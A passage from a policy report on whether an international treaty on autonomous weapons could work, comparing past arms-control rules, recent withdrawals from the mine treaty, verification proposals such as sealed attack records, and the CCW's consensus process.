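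Both sides had a reasonable case. The protocol might have led armies to retire millions of the least reliable bomblets, but it would also have given legal approval to newer ones, which had often failed in war at higher rates than their makers claimed. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons would face the same choice if the major powers offered a protocol that only restated existing law.

### Submarines in two world wars

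By custom, a warship had to stop an enemy merchant ship and make sure its crew was safe before sinking it. A surface cruiser could do this, but a submarine depended on hiding, was easy to ram or shell once it surfaced, and had no room for another ship's crew.

At the start of the First World War, German submarines mostly followed the custom of warning merchant ships before sinking them. Britain had armed some merchant ships, supposedly only for defence, but secretly told their captains to treat any approaching submarine as hostile. A submarine that surfaced to give a warning therefore risked being sunk. Germany declared a war zone around Britain in February 1915, and in May a German submarine torpedoed the liner *Lusitania*, killing more than 1,000 people. American protests led Germany to partly restrain its attacks until January 1917, when it declared unrestricted submarine warfare.

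Governments then wrote the old custom down again in the London Protocol of 1936. It forbade a submarine to sink a merchant ship without first putting everyone on board in a place of safety, unless the ship refused to stop or resisted. Germany accepted the protocol that year, and Hitler ordered his navy to obey such rules on 3 September 1939, the day Britain declared war. That evening a German submarine sank the liner *Athenia*, killing more than 100 people. The submarine's commander said he had mistaken the ship for an armed cruiser.

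Within weeks Germany was permitting attacks without warning on several kinds of merchant ship. Britain had armed its merchant ships again, and a crew with a radio could now report a submarine's position to the nearest warship. The US Navy abandoned the protocol within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, when it ordered unrestricted air and submarine warfare against Japan. The Nuremberg tribunal later found that Admiral Karl Dönitz, who had commanded Germany's submarines, had broken the protocol. It did not base his sentence on those breaches, partly because the British and American navies had fought in much the same way.

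The rules on submarine warfare failed because obeying them took away the submarine's main advantage and exposed its crew to attack. They failed despite public disgust and survivors' evidence of what had happened.

A rule that an operator must watch and be able to stop an autonomous weapon throughout its flight could come under the same strain. The operator needs a radio link, which an enemy can jam or trace to the operator's position. Jamming is so common in Ukraine that armies already fit drones with software to guide the last part of the flight. Two commanders who began a war keeping the link might both give it up within months. Limits on targets, area and time that people set before launch do not require a signal, so they should last longer in battle. However, a munition confined to half an hour and a few square kilometres will miss some targets.

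### The withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

Lithuania became the first country to leave the cluster munitions treaty when its withdrawal took effect in March 2025, according to Human Rights Watch's *Leaving the Landmine Ban Treaty Puts Civilians at Risk* (2025). The mine treaty had lost no members for more than 25 years before five left within two months of each other.

| State | Gave notice | Left the mine treaty |
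|---|---|---|
| Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

The Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* describes these five withdrawals as the most from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. All five governments cited the danger from Russia, which never joined the treaty and has used anti-personnel mines extensively in Ukraine. Prime Minister Donald Tusk said Poland could now mine its eastern border within 48 hours if a threat emerged, according to Reuters' *Poland can mine border within 48 hours after Ottawa Convention exit* (2026). The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026) reports that Poland intends to acquire almost 15 million mines and that Finland plans to start producing one million in 2028.

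Human Rights Watch thinks the governments wanted mainly to show that they would do anything to defend themselves, and that the mines may hurt their own citizens more than an invader. But orders on that scale suggest that at least Poland expects to use the mines. Norway also borders Russia and has stayed in the treaty, so living next to Russia does not by itself explain the decision to leave.

Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because a member that is at war when its six-month notice period ends remains bound until the war is over. In July 2025 it instead announced that it was suspending the treaty's operation while it fought Russia. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) says that the treaty does not allow this and that Ukraine, though still a member, has since acquired, produced and used new mines, including types dropped by drones.

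The treaty still had 162 members in November 2026, after Lebanon joined during a conflict and the Marshall Islands and Tonga joined in peacetime. But the exits were concentrated among countries that thought they might have to fight a neighbour outside the treaty. Four of the five that left, Poland and the Baltic states, also co-sponsored the American Draft Articles on autonomous weapons, which would create no new prohibitions. It would be hard to persuade them to give up a weapon that Russia keeps.

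A protocol on autonomous weapons under the CCW would be slightly harder to leave. The convention requires a year's notice and keeps a departing state bound until the end of any war it is fighting. These terms would not have stopped Ukraine, but they would give other governments longer to change a departing state's mind.

### Why some agreements hold

Scharre and Lamberth explain this record by how much states want a limit and how easily they can keep it. States want a limit more when a weapon seems especially cruel, indiscriminate or destabilising, and less when it is militarily useful. Usefulness usually matters most. Chemical weapons are far less destructive than nuclear weapons, yet states banned chemical weapons and kept nuclear ones because no other weapon can replace them.

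How easily states can keep a limit on weapons depends on whether it is clear, whether soldiers can obey it in practice, whether rivals can see violations, and how many countries have to take part. A ban on gas is easier to keep than a rule that allows bombing military targets near cities but not the cities themselves. In the Second World War, both sides in western Europe did not use gas against each other, but restraint on bombing cities broke down after German aircraft hit central London by mistake.

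A clearly worded ban can still miss what it was meant to prevent. Governments agreed in 1899 to ban projectiles that spread poison gas, but the wording did not mention canisters opened on the ground, which Germany used to begin its large gas attacks in 1915. Scharre and Lamberth therefore recommend that rules for weapons that do not exist yet focus on what a weapon is intended to do, since technical details soon change. In September 2026, the expert group instead defined autonomous weapons by what they can do. A rule based on intent worked for lasers partly because an engineer has to build a laser specifically to blind people, whereas a software update can make a drone autonomous.

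The ratings below apply four of these criteria to the agreements. They are judgments, and a general might well rate the military value of a mine differently than a surgeon would.

| Weapon and rule | Military value | Clarity of the line | Ease of checking | Public revulsion | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sea contact mines, 1907 | High | Clear for drifting mines, loose for the rest | Low before use | Moderate | Seldom formally binding; influenced custom |
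| Submarines, 1936 | Very high | Blurred once merchant ships had guns | High | High | Collapsed within weeks |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Moderate; substitutes exist | High | Moderate; doctors can recognise the injuries | High | No known use in war by 2015 |
| Scattered mines, 1996 | High | High; numerical limits | Low without tests | High | Failure rates uncertain |
| Anti-personnel mines, 1997 | Moderate; higher on a threatened border | High | Moderate; mines stay in the ground | Very high | Most members comply; five left |
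| Cluster munitions, 2008 | High | Simple promise, complex definition | Moderate; unexploded bomblets remain | High | Members complied to 2022; others used them |

Revulsion is high in most rows of the table, including the worst failure, so it does little to explain why some rules lasted. Military value explains more, though judgments of it depend partly on hindsight. In 1997, many European governments thought they had little use for anti-personnel mines. Some changed their minds after Russia invaded Ukraine, although the mines had barely changed.

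Scharre and Lamberth also find that whether an agreement is legally binding has had little or no effect on its success. Armies have broken treaties and kept informal understandings. This finding is awkward for governments that have spent years arguing over whether a text on autonomous weapons should be binding. But states choose informal understandings when they already want much the same thing, which makes those agreements easier to keep. Legal form also affects how a government leaves. Poland had to announce its exit from the mine treaty and wait six months, whereas a government can drop a voluntary guideline without telling anyone.

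Scharre and Lamberth think fear of retaliation keeps armies within the rules during a war. In the Second World War, Germany murdered people with poison gas but did not use it against powers that could retaliate with gas. The mine treaty has little of this protection because its members give up mines whatever their enemies do. The five governments that left the treaty were facing an enemy that had made no such commitment.

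### Where autonomous weapons fit

Autonomous weapons as a whole resemble submarines more than any of the weapons that states have managed to ban. They are useful, several armies already own them, and strict human supervision would reduce their main advantages, which are speed and the ability to work without a radio link. Rivals cannot easily see whether a missile chose its own target. The parts are also cheap and widely available, so more countries would have to cooperate than in the Cold War, when two countries could settle most questions about long-range missiles.

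The prospects look different for each of the two bans that the ICRC wants.

| Proposed rule | Military value of what states would give up | Clarity of the line | Ease of checking | Public revulsion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on unpredictable weapons | Low; commanders want weapons to do what they expect | Low; no agreed threshold | Low | Moderate |
| Ban on weapons that target people | Moderate, and probably rising | Fairly high | Low; a strike may look like a piloted one | High |
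| Limit to objects that are military by nature | Moderate | Fairly high for radars and tanks | Moderate, from patterns of strikes | Low |

States should find the first ban the easiest to accept because they would give up little, but each could draw the line where it suits them. The ban on weapons that target people is simpler. A soldier can remember "no machine may hunt people", and the wording follows the mine treaty's definition, which governments have applied for almost thirty years. But armies would have to give up weapons they may come to value highly, especially if drones that recognise infantry prove effective against troops in trenches.

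Existing guns that shoot down missiles would not prevent either ban. Negotiators won the support of the large military powers for the 1995 ban on blinding lasers by leaving laser range-finders out of it, and they excluded some advanced anti-tank shells from the cluster munitions treaty for a similar reason. The equivalent compromise here would be to let navies keep their missile defences.

### The blinding-laser analogy

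Campaigners like the ban on blinding lasers as a precedent because states adopted it under the CCW itself, before the weapon was in use. Human Rights Watch made the fullest version of the argument in 2015. It said that blinding lasers and autonomous weapons both offended the public conscience, threatened civilians, could spread quickly to terrorists and repressive governments, and raised doubts that existing law did not settle. In both cases critics also worried that a ban would hold back useful technology. That fear proved groundless for lasers, which went on to guide bombs and correct eyesight.

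Crootof, a law professor, objects that blinding lasers and autonomous weapons have little else in common. She combined her own study of earlier bans with one by the legal scholar Sean Watts to list twelve conditions that favour a ban's success. Among them are that the weapon is ineffective, that armies can achieve the same military result in other ways, that the ban is narrow and clear, and that outsiders can identify violations. Autonomous weapons met only one of the twelve, an active public campaign. The laser ban met most, partly because armies knew exactly what they were giving up and a dazzler could often serve the same purpose.

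Her objection is consistent with blinding lasers having some military value, which Scharre and Lamberth think they would have had. An army could surely have used them to blind enemy gunners from a distance. The important difference is that armies had substitutes for the lasers, while a ship's captain has none for an automatic gun when a missile is seconds away.

Human Rights Watch had already conceded that blinding lasers were one kind of device, while autonomous weapons are a broad class that might transform war. It concluded that this made a ban more necessary. That may be true, but Crootof was asking whether a ban would succeed, and a greater need does not make success more likely, as nuclear weapons show.

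Some of her assessment is out of date. In 2015 she found little commitment among states, but campaigners now count 130 in favour of a binding treaty. She also wrote that autonomous weapons had no history of related regulation, but they do if a mine is a crude autonomous weapon, as the ICRC maintains, because mines have been regulated since 1907. But armies have had another decade to put autonomy into their weapons, which makes a ban before first use harder to achieve. In *How not to stop the killer robots*, Rosert and Sauer compared the campaign against autonomous weapons with those against blinding lasers and anti-personnel mines. They concluded that its strategy copied earlier successes too closely and was unlikely to produce a binding instrument in the CCW.

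The blinding laser ban is a much better analogy for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people than for a ban on all autonomous weapons. An army that gave up autonomous weapons that target people could still attack infantry with remotely controlled drones, as it can use dazzlers instead of blinding lasers. How well those drones work depends on jamming. If operators can usually keep their link, armies would give up little, and the ban might last as the laser ban has. If they usually lose it, armies will face the same pressure to break the rules as submarine captains did in 1939.

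## Whether compliance could be checked and whether rivals would hold back

A government could promise to keep people in charge of its drones and break the promise unnoticed, and it might suspect its rivals of doing the same. People who survive a drone strike can describe the drone, but they cannot tell whether a pilot or software chose the target. Submarine attacks were easier to check, because when a German submarine sank a merchant ship without warning, the survivors could usually report that.

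### The same drone under two kinds of control

About 40 countries had armed drones when the physicist Jürgen Altmann wrote *Verification Is Possible* (2024). He pointed out that the same aircraft could attack under remote control or on its own, with only the control software differing. An inspector would have to read that software to tell whether a drone could attack on its own, and armed forces would consider that far too intrusive.

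Inspecting a drone's software would prove little, because the software can be changed between inspections. Inspectors might confirm on Monday that every drone at a base needs a pilot's command before it attacks. On Tuesday an engineer could install an update that removes this requirement, then restore the old version before the next inspection. Altmann concluded that it is virtually impossible to confirm in advance that a drone cannot attack autonomously. An American national commission on AI had also called arms control of AI-enabled weapons "currently technically unverifiable".

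A few weapons are easier to judge. The original Harpy works only autonomously, so anyone who recognises the wreckage knows how it attacked. A ban on all armed uncrewed vehicles would also be fairly easy to check, because inspectors can see whether a vehicle has bomb bays or gun mounts and whether it has room for a crew. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, called such a ban "straightforward to verify". But many armies now rely too heavily on armed drones to give them up, and none of the main proposals in Geneva includes such a ban.

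### What the Libya inquiry could not establish

In March 2020, during Libya's civil war, forces loyal to the UN-backed government in Tripoli began an offensive against Khalifa Haftar's army. Turkey supported them, and its weapons included the Kargu-2, a small four-rotor loitering munition. A year later, the UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which monitored the arms embargo, wrote that larger armed drones "or" autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2 had hunted down Haftar's retreating soldiers and supply convoys. It added that the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity".

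The panel did not go as far as several news outlets, which took this to mean that robots might have hunted people on their own for the first time. The word "or" makes it unclear which weapon attacked whom, and a drone that can attack without a data link may still have had one. The sentence about programming has no footnote. The government's forces were also firing howitzers and rockets, so it is hard to attribute any particular death to a Kargu-2.

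Turkish officials denied the story. Military sources told Al-Monitor (*Turkish drone sets international buzz over killer robots*, 2021) that Turkey had used the Kargu-2 in Libya several times but had not let it select and hit targets by itself. EurAsian Times reported that the head of STM, which makes the drone, said an operator had to press a button. But STM had advertised machine learning that let the drone respond to targets including people.

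*Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Rešlová's teaching case in the ICRC's online casebook, reprints an article in which two specialists disagree about the episode. Zachary Kallenborn thought the panel "heavily implies" that the drones used machine learning in the attack. Jack McDonald of King's College London replied that the Kargu-2 could be used autonomously, but that "we don't necessarily know if it was". Kallenborn conceded that the drone looks exactly the same whether or not it is operating autonomously.

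The control station's recordings or the mission settings might have settled the question, but the panel had no power to seize them. It complained that Turkey and two other states had replied inadequately or not at all, even about arms shipments. If Turkey's account is true, Turkey had no good way to prove it. An honest government therefore has its own reason to want a verification system, because without one it has to ask its critics to take its word.

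### Why chemical inspectors have an easier job

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) is the usual model for arms inspectors. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes how it works. Members declare their production and storage sites, and inspectors visit them. The organisation sorts chemicals into schedules by how easily they could be misused, and compares the declarations with trade and factory records. Inspectors can test samples for traces of a banned agent. A member that suspects another of cheating can request a surprise visit, called a challenge inspection.

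Almost none of this transfers neatly to autonomous weapons. A sample from a factory floor may contain a nerve agent's breakdown products weeks after the staff have cleaned up, whereas a deleted program may leave nothing on a drone for an inspector to find. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) similarly contrasts uranium enrichment, which inspectors can measure, with computation in a data centre, which would leave no physical trace to show whether it was permitted or forbidden. A chemical arsenal also requires tonnes of material and specialised plants, while an army can copy a program to ten thousand drones in an afternoon.

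The chemical weapons system has weaknesses, though. In the convention's first 25 years, no member asked for a challenge inspection, partly because accusing another government is politically risky. Syria joined in 2013, gave up a declared stockpile and went on using chemical weapons. Even so, investigators collected samples and attributed several of those attacks to the Syrian air force.

### Sealed records of each attack

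Mark Gubrud and Altmann, both members of a group of scientists who campaign against autonomous weapons, proposed checking the attack instead of the drone. They had in mind a strict treaty, under which a person must select every target and order every attack, with exceptions for some missile defences. An armed force would have to keep proof that a person had done so. The proof would work like this:

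1. The control station records what the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls, the commands given, and the identities of the operator and the responsible commander.
2. Software turns this recording into a hash, a short code calculated from the whole file. If anyone later changes a single bit of the recording, it will no longer produce the same code.
3. A "glass box", so called because its hardware and software are open to inspection, stores the hash with the time of the command.
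4. The station sends the code to a second glass box on the drone. That box also notes when the weapon fired and stores a hash of the drone's own data.
5. Inspectors from a treaty organisation collect the codes regularly. The armed force keeps the recordings.
6. Months later, the organisation asks for the recording of a particular attack, calculates its hash again and compares the two codes.

The drone must have fired after the command, and the code in its glass box shows that it was in contact with that control station. Anyone who stole the organisation's database would get only meaningless codes. Altmann argues that the equipment would cost little, because armed forces already record remote-controlled attacks and hashing software is widely used. The organisation could investigate attacks picked at random or ones that seemed suspicious. He suggests two warning signs: a reaction too fast for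 a person, and a swarm that splits into more groups than the available operators could control.

The recordings could also expose approvals that are only a formality. If an officer approved a strike after glancing at a blurred image for four seconds, investigators would see the image and how long the officer looked at it.

A hash proves that nobody has altered a recording since it was sealed, but not that the recording was genuine to begin with. An army could let software choose the target and have a sergeant press a button on camera. Gubrud and Altmann admit that it is difficult to prove that a particular person really gave a command. Altmann adds that nobody has yet studied systematically how states might cheat the scheme. The most obvious way is to keep some drones off the register, so that they have no glass boxes, and deny owning them.

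Drones that destroy themselves in the attack, such as the Kargu-2, also make compliance harder to check. Altmann proposes that such a drone send its data to the control station just before it strikes. That works only if the radio link survives, and in Ukraine jamming often cuts it before impact. The station would still have a record of the pilot choosing a tank, but not of whether the drone then hit that tank or switched to another target.

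The scheme also only partly fits the ICRC's proposals, because they would leave some autonomous attacks lawful. For those attacks, an army could seal the commander's written order before launch. If the munition came down 10 kilometres outside its authorised area, investigators could prove the breach from the order and the crater. They would also need the software in the sealed file to find out what targets the munition was programmed to seek.

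### Audits, tests and reports

Other methods would detect a weapons programme rather than a single illegal attack. Effective autonomous weapons need extensive testing, and Gubrud and Altmann think a large test programme would be hard to hide. Altmann would require states to admit observers to military exercises and inspectors to bases, and to exchange photographs and basic data on their remotely controlled weapons. European states already do this for tanks and artillery under the Vienna Document, a set of confidence-building measures.

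Observers at an exercise could ask the host to jam its own drones and watch whether any still found targets that nobody had assigned. But the host could install more restricted software for the exercise, and an army can rehearse a lot in simulation. Observers would therefore be more likely to catch a careless violator than a careful one.

National reports are cheaper still. A treaty could require each state to list its autonomous weapons, the result of each legal review and any strike on the wrong target. Governments would be reporting on themselves, but false statements are risky when journalists, defectors and rival intelligence services may contradict them. Gubrud and Altmann say the campaigner-run Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor became the mine treaty's de facto verification mechanism. Inspectors would also learn more from an engineer who wrote a forbidden software update than from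 the drone that carried it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes protecting whistleblowers and letting an international body interview staff.

Most recent research on verifying AI agreements concerns data centres. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes devices that tap a data centre's network, and tamper-proof servers that stop working if someone breaks the rules. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates on-site inspection as ready to use, but notes that it is labour-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Those limits would be much worse for drones, because inspectors might manage a few hundred large data centres, but one country, Ukraine, says it made more than two million drones in 2024.

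*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that special chips might let states prove to each other that their drones require a human in the loop. The chip would enforce the rule and confirm that it was doing so without revealing the rest of the software. An engineer could not remove the rule in a software update without breaking the chip's guarantee. But the guarantee would cover only that chip. A drone might carry a second, ordinary processor that takes over after launch, and the processors that recognise targets are cheap commercial parts. The idea is still a research proposal.

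| Method | What it could reveal | How a state might defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed records | Whether someone gave a command before an attack | Stage the command, or use unregistered drones |
| Audit after an incident | Why one strike went wrong | Refuse access, or lose the data |
| Observation of exercises | Large-scale training with autonomous attack | Load different software for the visit |
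| National reports | Declared weapons and reviews | Leave things out |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Hidden orders and software | Intimidate staff |
| Guaranteed chips | Whether the chip enforces a human command | Add a second processor |

No method in the table is adequate alone, but together they would force a cheat to fake recordings, hide drones, mislead observers and keep engineers quiet. Gubrud and Altmann, in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, argue that inspections and national intelligence should expose any violation large enough to threaten another state's security. That is plausible for a fleet of autonomous bombers, but much less so for software that an army keeps on a server and installs on the first day of a war.

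### Inspection and military secrets

Inspectors could find more if governments let them see more. Coe and Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) explains why governments refuse. It models a bargain between a state that might arm in secret and a rival that wants to monitor it. The deal works only if monitoring reveals enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the rival would do better to exploit the information than to keep the agreement.

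Let *t* stand for how open the inspected state is. The first condition sets a minimum, *t*min, and the second a maximum, *t*max. A deal based on inspections is possible only if *t*min ≤ *t*max. If inspections revealed only cheating, there would be no maximum, and in the model the two sides could always reach a deal by agreeing to as much inspection as necessary, however tempting it was to cheat. Coe and Vaynman therefore blame the rarity of arms control on what else inspectors learn, not on mistrust alone.

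Coe and Vaynman's starkest case is Iraq, which had no weapons of mass destruction after the mid-1990s yet obstructed the most intrusive inspections. They argue that Saddam Hussein feared the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow him. The obstruction made Iraq seem to be hiding weapons and contributed to the 2003 invasion. Between the world wars, the great powers managed to limit only their largest warships, which spies could count without anyone's permission. The Cold War superpowers likewise preferred to limit weapons that each could monitor from outside.

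According to Coe and Vaynman, the trade-off is worst when a weapon is small, quick to produce, similar to civilian goods and kept near other secrets. Autonomous drones meet all four conditions. To check compliance, a rival would need to read the drone's software, which contains its target library, its sensors' errors and its methods for coping with jamming. If a type of radar were missing from the library, the rival would know to use that radar. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) observe in *Dual Use Deception* that states want to curb a military technology without giving up its valuable civilian uses. This is difficult with autonomous drones because their cameras and processors are much like those in delivery drones and cars.

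Sealed records are a sensible response to this problem because they postpone disclosure. Inspectors hold only codes while the information is sensitive. Altmann expects a delay of months, probably not much more than a year, before an army hands over the recordings. But wars can last longer. An enemy who saw a 2024 recording in 2026 would still learn how clear a drone's camera images are at night and how its pilots choose targets.

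Political change can shift both limits. Vaynman argues in a book on arms control between adversaries that uncertainty created by a change of leader or by social unrest can make agreements possible, some of them with intensive verification. AMC Insights (2026), a publication from Uppsala University, gives a bleaker view of the present. New START, the last treaty under which the United States and Russia verified each other's nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026 without a successor. The two governments are unlikely to resume verification by opening their drone software to inspection.

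### When cheating pays

A small model shows how good detection has to be. Suppose a state that obeys the rules gets 0. If it cheats and nobody notices, it gains 3. If others detect the cheating, it loses 5, through sanctions, lost allies or an enemy that arms in response. The numbers are invented, and only their proportions matter. If *p* is the probability of detection, cheating is worth, on average:

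3(1 − *p*) − 5*p* = 3 − 8*p*

Complying is better than cheating once *p*, the chance of detection, exceeds 3/8 (37.5%), because the expected gain from cheating is then negative. In general, *p* must exceed *G*/(*G* + *C*) for complying to be better, where *G* is the gain from undetected cheating and *C* is the loss from detected cheating.

With autonomous weapons, the chance of detection may be nearer 10%. Complying would then be the better choice only if 0.1 × *C* were greater than 0.9 × 3, so the penalty *C* would have to exceed 27, which is nine times the gain. Few governments would impose a penalty that severe on a major power over a software update.

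The more often a state cheated, the more likely random audits of sealed records would be to catch it. Suppose auditors examine 2% of all attacks and recognise every illegal one they examine. They would have a 2% chance of catching a single illegal attack. After 24 such attacks, the chance that they have caught at least one is 1 − 0.98²⁴, or about 38%, just above the threshold. After 100 it is 87%. Audits could therefore deter an army from routinely making autonomous attacks, but they would hardly deter it from launching one in an emergency.

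Small changes to the assumptions move the threshold a long way.

| Changed assumption | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|
| None | More than 37.5% |
| A war begins, and undetected cheating now gains 10 | More than 66.7% |
| Others punish only half the cheating they detect; otherwise the cheat keeps its gain of 3 | More than 75% |
| The rival is already cheating, so obeying the rules costs 4 | More than 87.5% |

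The third row is realistic. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, complains that Washington tends not to call out violations, in order to protect the agreement. The last row describes a spiral in which a government that believes, rightly or wrongly, that its rival has cheated needs much stronger assurance to keep complying itself.

The model omits several things, including the secrets that inspections reveal. A state under inspection loses these whether or not it cheats, so the loss doesn't change the threshold, but it may keep the state from ever joining. The model also omits false accusations, some of which a badly designed audit would produce. Finally, it treats a state as a single calculating person. In practice, a minister who wants to cheat needs engineers, lawyers and officers to go along, and some may refuse because the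 order is illegal.

### What armies gain from autonomy

How much a state gains by cheating depends on what autonomy adds in battle, and most of the evidence comes from the war in Ukraine. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, reported in February 2025 that 60% to 80% of Ukraine's remotely piloted attack drones failed to reach their targets, for several reasons including jamming.

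Terminal guidance, the software that takes over for the last part of the flight, is meant to reduce these losses. In March 2025 Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, wrote that autonomous navigation raised the share of successful attacks from 10–20% to around 70–80%. An army needs five to ten drones for each hit at the lower rates and fewer than two at the higher rates.

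Her figures have circulated widely, but they do not come from a published trial. They also do not match the estimate by Watling and Reynolds, which implies that 20–40% of drones got through without any such improvement. From that starting point, a rise to 70–80% would multiply the success rate by roughly two to four, which is still a large gain. The result will also vary with the weather, the target and how well the enemy hides. Companies that sell guidance modules make similar claims, but they have an obvious interest in high numbers.

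The expert group's description of autonomous weapons does not cover terminal guidance, in which a drone homes in on a target its pilot has chosen. A treaty could therefore let armies keep the best-documented benefit of autonomy and ban only the next step, in which the drone searches for its own targets. But every army that buys terminal guidance also acquires most of what it would need to violate that ban.

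Both sides in Ukraine also avoid jamming by flying drones that unwind a fibre-optic cable many kilometres long behind them. Jamming doesn't affect the cable, so the pilot keeps control until impact. Cables snag, add weight and limit the drone's range, but they weaken the claim that only autonomy can defeat jamming.

Reports of drones that choose their own targets are much less certain than reports of terminal guidance.

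| System | Claim | Who made it | What is established |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kargu-2, Libya, 2020 | Attacked without needing a data link | UN panel; Turkey denies autonomous attacks | Turkey used the drone; its mode is unknown |
| Saker Scout, Ukraine, 2023 | Found and struck vehicles on its own, on a small scale | Its developer, to *New Scientist* | The drone exists; no independent record of such a strike |
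| Terminal guidance, Ukraine | Finishes the attack after the link fails | Soldiers, makers and researchers on both sides | In wide use; pilots normally choose the target |
| V2U, Russia, 2025 | Searches for and selects targets by itself | Ukrainian military intelligence | Wreckage contained a processor suited to AI; its use in each attack is unknown |

Ukraine's account of the V2U deserves some weight because its analysts took captured drones apart. But they are describing an enemy's weapon, and its powerful processor may be there to navigate by landmarks when satellite signals fail. Examining the wreckage cannot settle the matter, for the same reason that an inspection could not.

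Procurement is a better guide to what governments want. In August 2023 the Pentagon launched Replicator to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years, largely to counter China's bigger forces. According to press reports, only hundreds had been delivered by the deadline, but the Pentagon still asked Congress for $13.4 billion for autonomy and autonomous systems in the 2026 fiscal year. That request covers navigation, surveillance and uncrewed boats as well as weapons, so it does not show how much the Pentagon is spending on machines that select targets. President Trump vows in his 2025 security strategy that America will dominate autonomous weapons, according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*.

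China reveals less. In January 2026, state television showed a trial in which one soldier supervised a swarm of more than 200 drones. Nobody can meaningfully pick a target for each of 200 drones in a fast attack, so a swarm of that size would need either a lot of autonomy or a very simple plan. The broadcast was also propaganda, and a demonstration on a test range doesn't show that a weapon is ready for service. Russia set up a separate branch of its armed forces for uncrewed systems in 2025, which suggests a lasting commitment to drones but gives little indication of who will choose their targets.

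None of the three governments is behaving as if it expects a ban, and each can cite the other two as a reason not to hold back. The American case for speed rests heavily on China, and a Chinese planner who reads that the United States intends to dominate the field will conclude that China must move quickly too. Restraint may still be possible, since the superpowers were building missiles rapidly when they first agreed to limit them. But they could check compliance by counting each other's missile silos from space, and limits on autonomous weapons would be harder to verify.

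### Rules that work without inspectors

Treaty supporters answer much of this well by pointing out that the law of war has rarely depended on inspectors. Gubrud and Altmann list the bans on expanding bullets, on fragments that X-rays cannot detect and on blinding lasers. States regularly respect these bans, although none has compliance measures.

A prohibition works through ordinary military routine. Once a government accepts it, lawyers write it into the manuals and officers learn it in training. Procurement offices stop asking for the weapon, and companies that cannot sell it stop designing it. Allies may refuse to operate beside an army that uses it. When a war starts, the army doesn't have the weapon and would need time to improvise one. A minister who wanted to cheat would have to override many people who regard the rule as part of their job.

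The record is less reassuring than the list suggests. Armies had fairly good substitutes for blinding lasers and the other two weapons, and doctors can recognise the injuries those weapons cause, but an autonomous drone leaves the same wounds as a piloted one. The routine also protects a rule less well when cheating takes a software update instead of a new production line.

How much verification a rule needs depends on what a rival could gain by breaking it. A ban on unpredictable weapons needs the least, because an enemy that secretly broke it would gain little that others would have to match. Legal reviews, training and public reporting might be enough. A ban on weapons that target people is more tempting to break, because a drone that can keep hunting infantry despite jamming could win ground. Sealed records and audits would be worthwhile for this ban, mainly to reassure governments that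 are inclined to obey it.

The hardest case is a weapon that threatens a rival's main forces, such as a swarm built to destroy the rival's air defences in the first hour of a war. States fear a hidden advantage most in this case, and the ICRC's bans would not cover such a swarm if it attacked only radars and launchers. Gubrud and Altmann thought their scheme was enough for weapons aimed at people and at lesser military targets. They expected states to need stronger measures for strategic weapons, and left those measures for later protocols.

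## Whether a forum that needs consensus can produce the rules

A CCW meeting decides by consensus, which means a text passes without a vote if no party formally objects. A government that dislikes a text can let it pass and put its own reading on record, as Turkey did in September 2026. The 128 parties can therefore want different things, as long as each prefers the text to the trouble of blocking it. States adopted protocols this way in 1995 on blinding lasers and in 2003 on explosives left behind after a war. Agreement on autonomous weapons is harder because governments have lost very little by objecting.

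### What consensus has produced since 2013

The CCW's parties took up the subject in 2013, when they asked their chair to convene an informal meeting of experts, according to Digital Watch. They have since given the experts increasingly ambitious tasks.

| Agreed in | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Discuss questions raised by the technology | Three informal meetings, 2014–2016 |
| 2016 | Explore options in a formal expert group | Eleven guiding principles, 2019 |
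| 2021 | "Consider proposals and elaborate" possible measures | Ten days of meetings in 2022, but no instrument |
| 2023 | "Formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" | Report of 4 September 2026 |
| 2026 | Elaborate an instrument and recommend its legal form | Due in 2028 |

The guiding principles of 2019 required little of any state. They restate existing law and human responsibility, say that states should consider the risk of hacking or theft when acquiring these weapons, and ban nothing. One of them describes the CCW as an appropriate framework for the subject, which helps governments that want to keep the talks there.

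Most countries at the 2021 review conference wanted to start negotiating new law. Human Rights Watch mainly blamed Russia, the United States, India and Israel for stopping them. But the consensus rule also worked against the United States, whose proposal to spend two years on a voluntary code of conduct received little support. Portugal suggested a compendium of how existing law applies, which other delegations thought inadequate. The conference agreed only to hold ten days of meetings in 2022, if finances allowed.

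The 2023 mandate was more productive. A briefing by the Dutch government, which chaired the group, calls it a "carefully crafted formula" (Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*). The experts were to "formulate" rather than "negotiate", but the phrase "elements of an instrument" implied that an instrument might follow. They were to work "without prejudging its nature", so one delegation could imagine a treaty and another a set of guidelines. The parties hoped the group would finish before the end of 2025, according to the United Nations' *Final report* (2025), but it needed until September 2026.

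The convention was struggling by then. In September 2025 none of the three regional groups could find a candidate to chair that year's meeting of the parties. Arthur Kafeero of Uganda agreed to chair it on the understanding that it would last one day instead of three and have no general debate, and Reaching Critical Will timed the meeting at 31 minutes.

### The agreement of September 2026

Pressure for negotiations grew during the group's final year. At the start of its March 2026 session, over 40 states were ready to negotiate on the basis of the chair's draft. By the end of the week, over 70 were, according to WILPF, a women's peace organisation.

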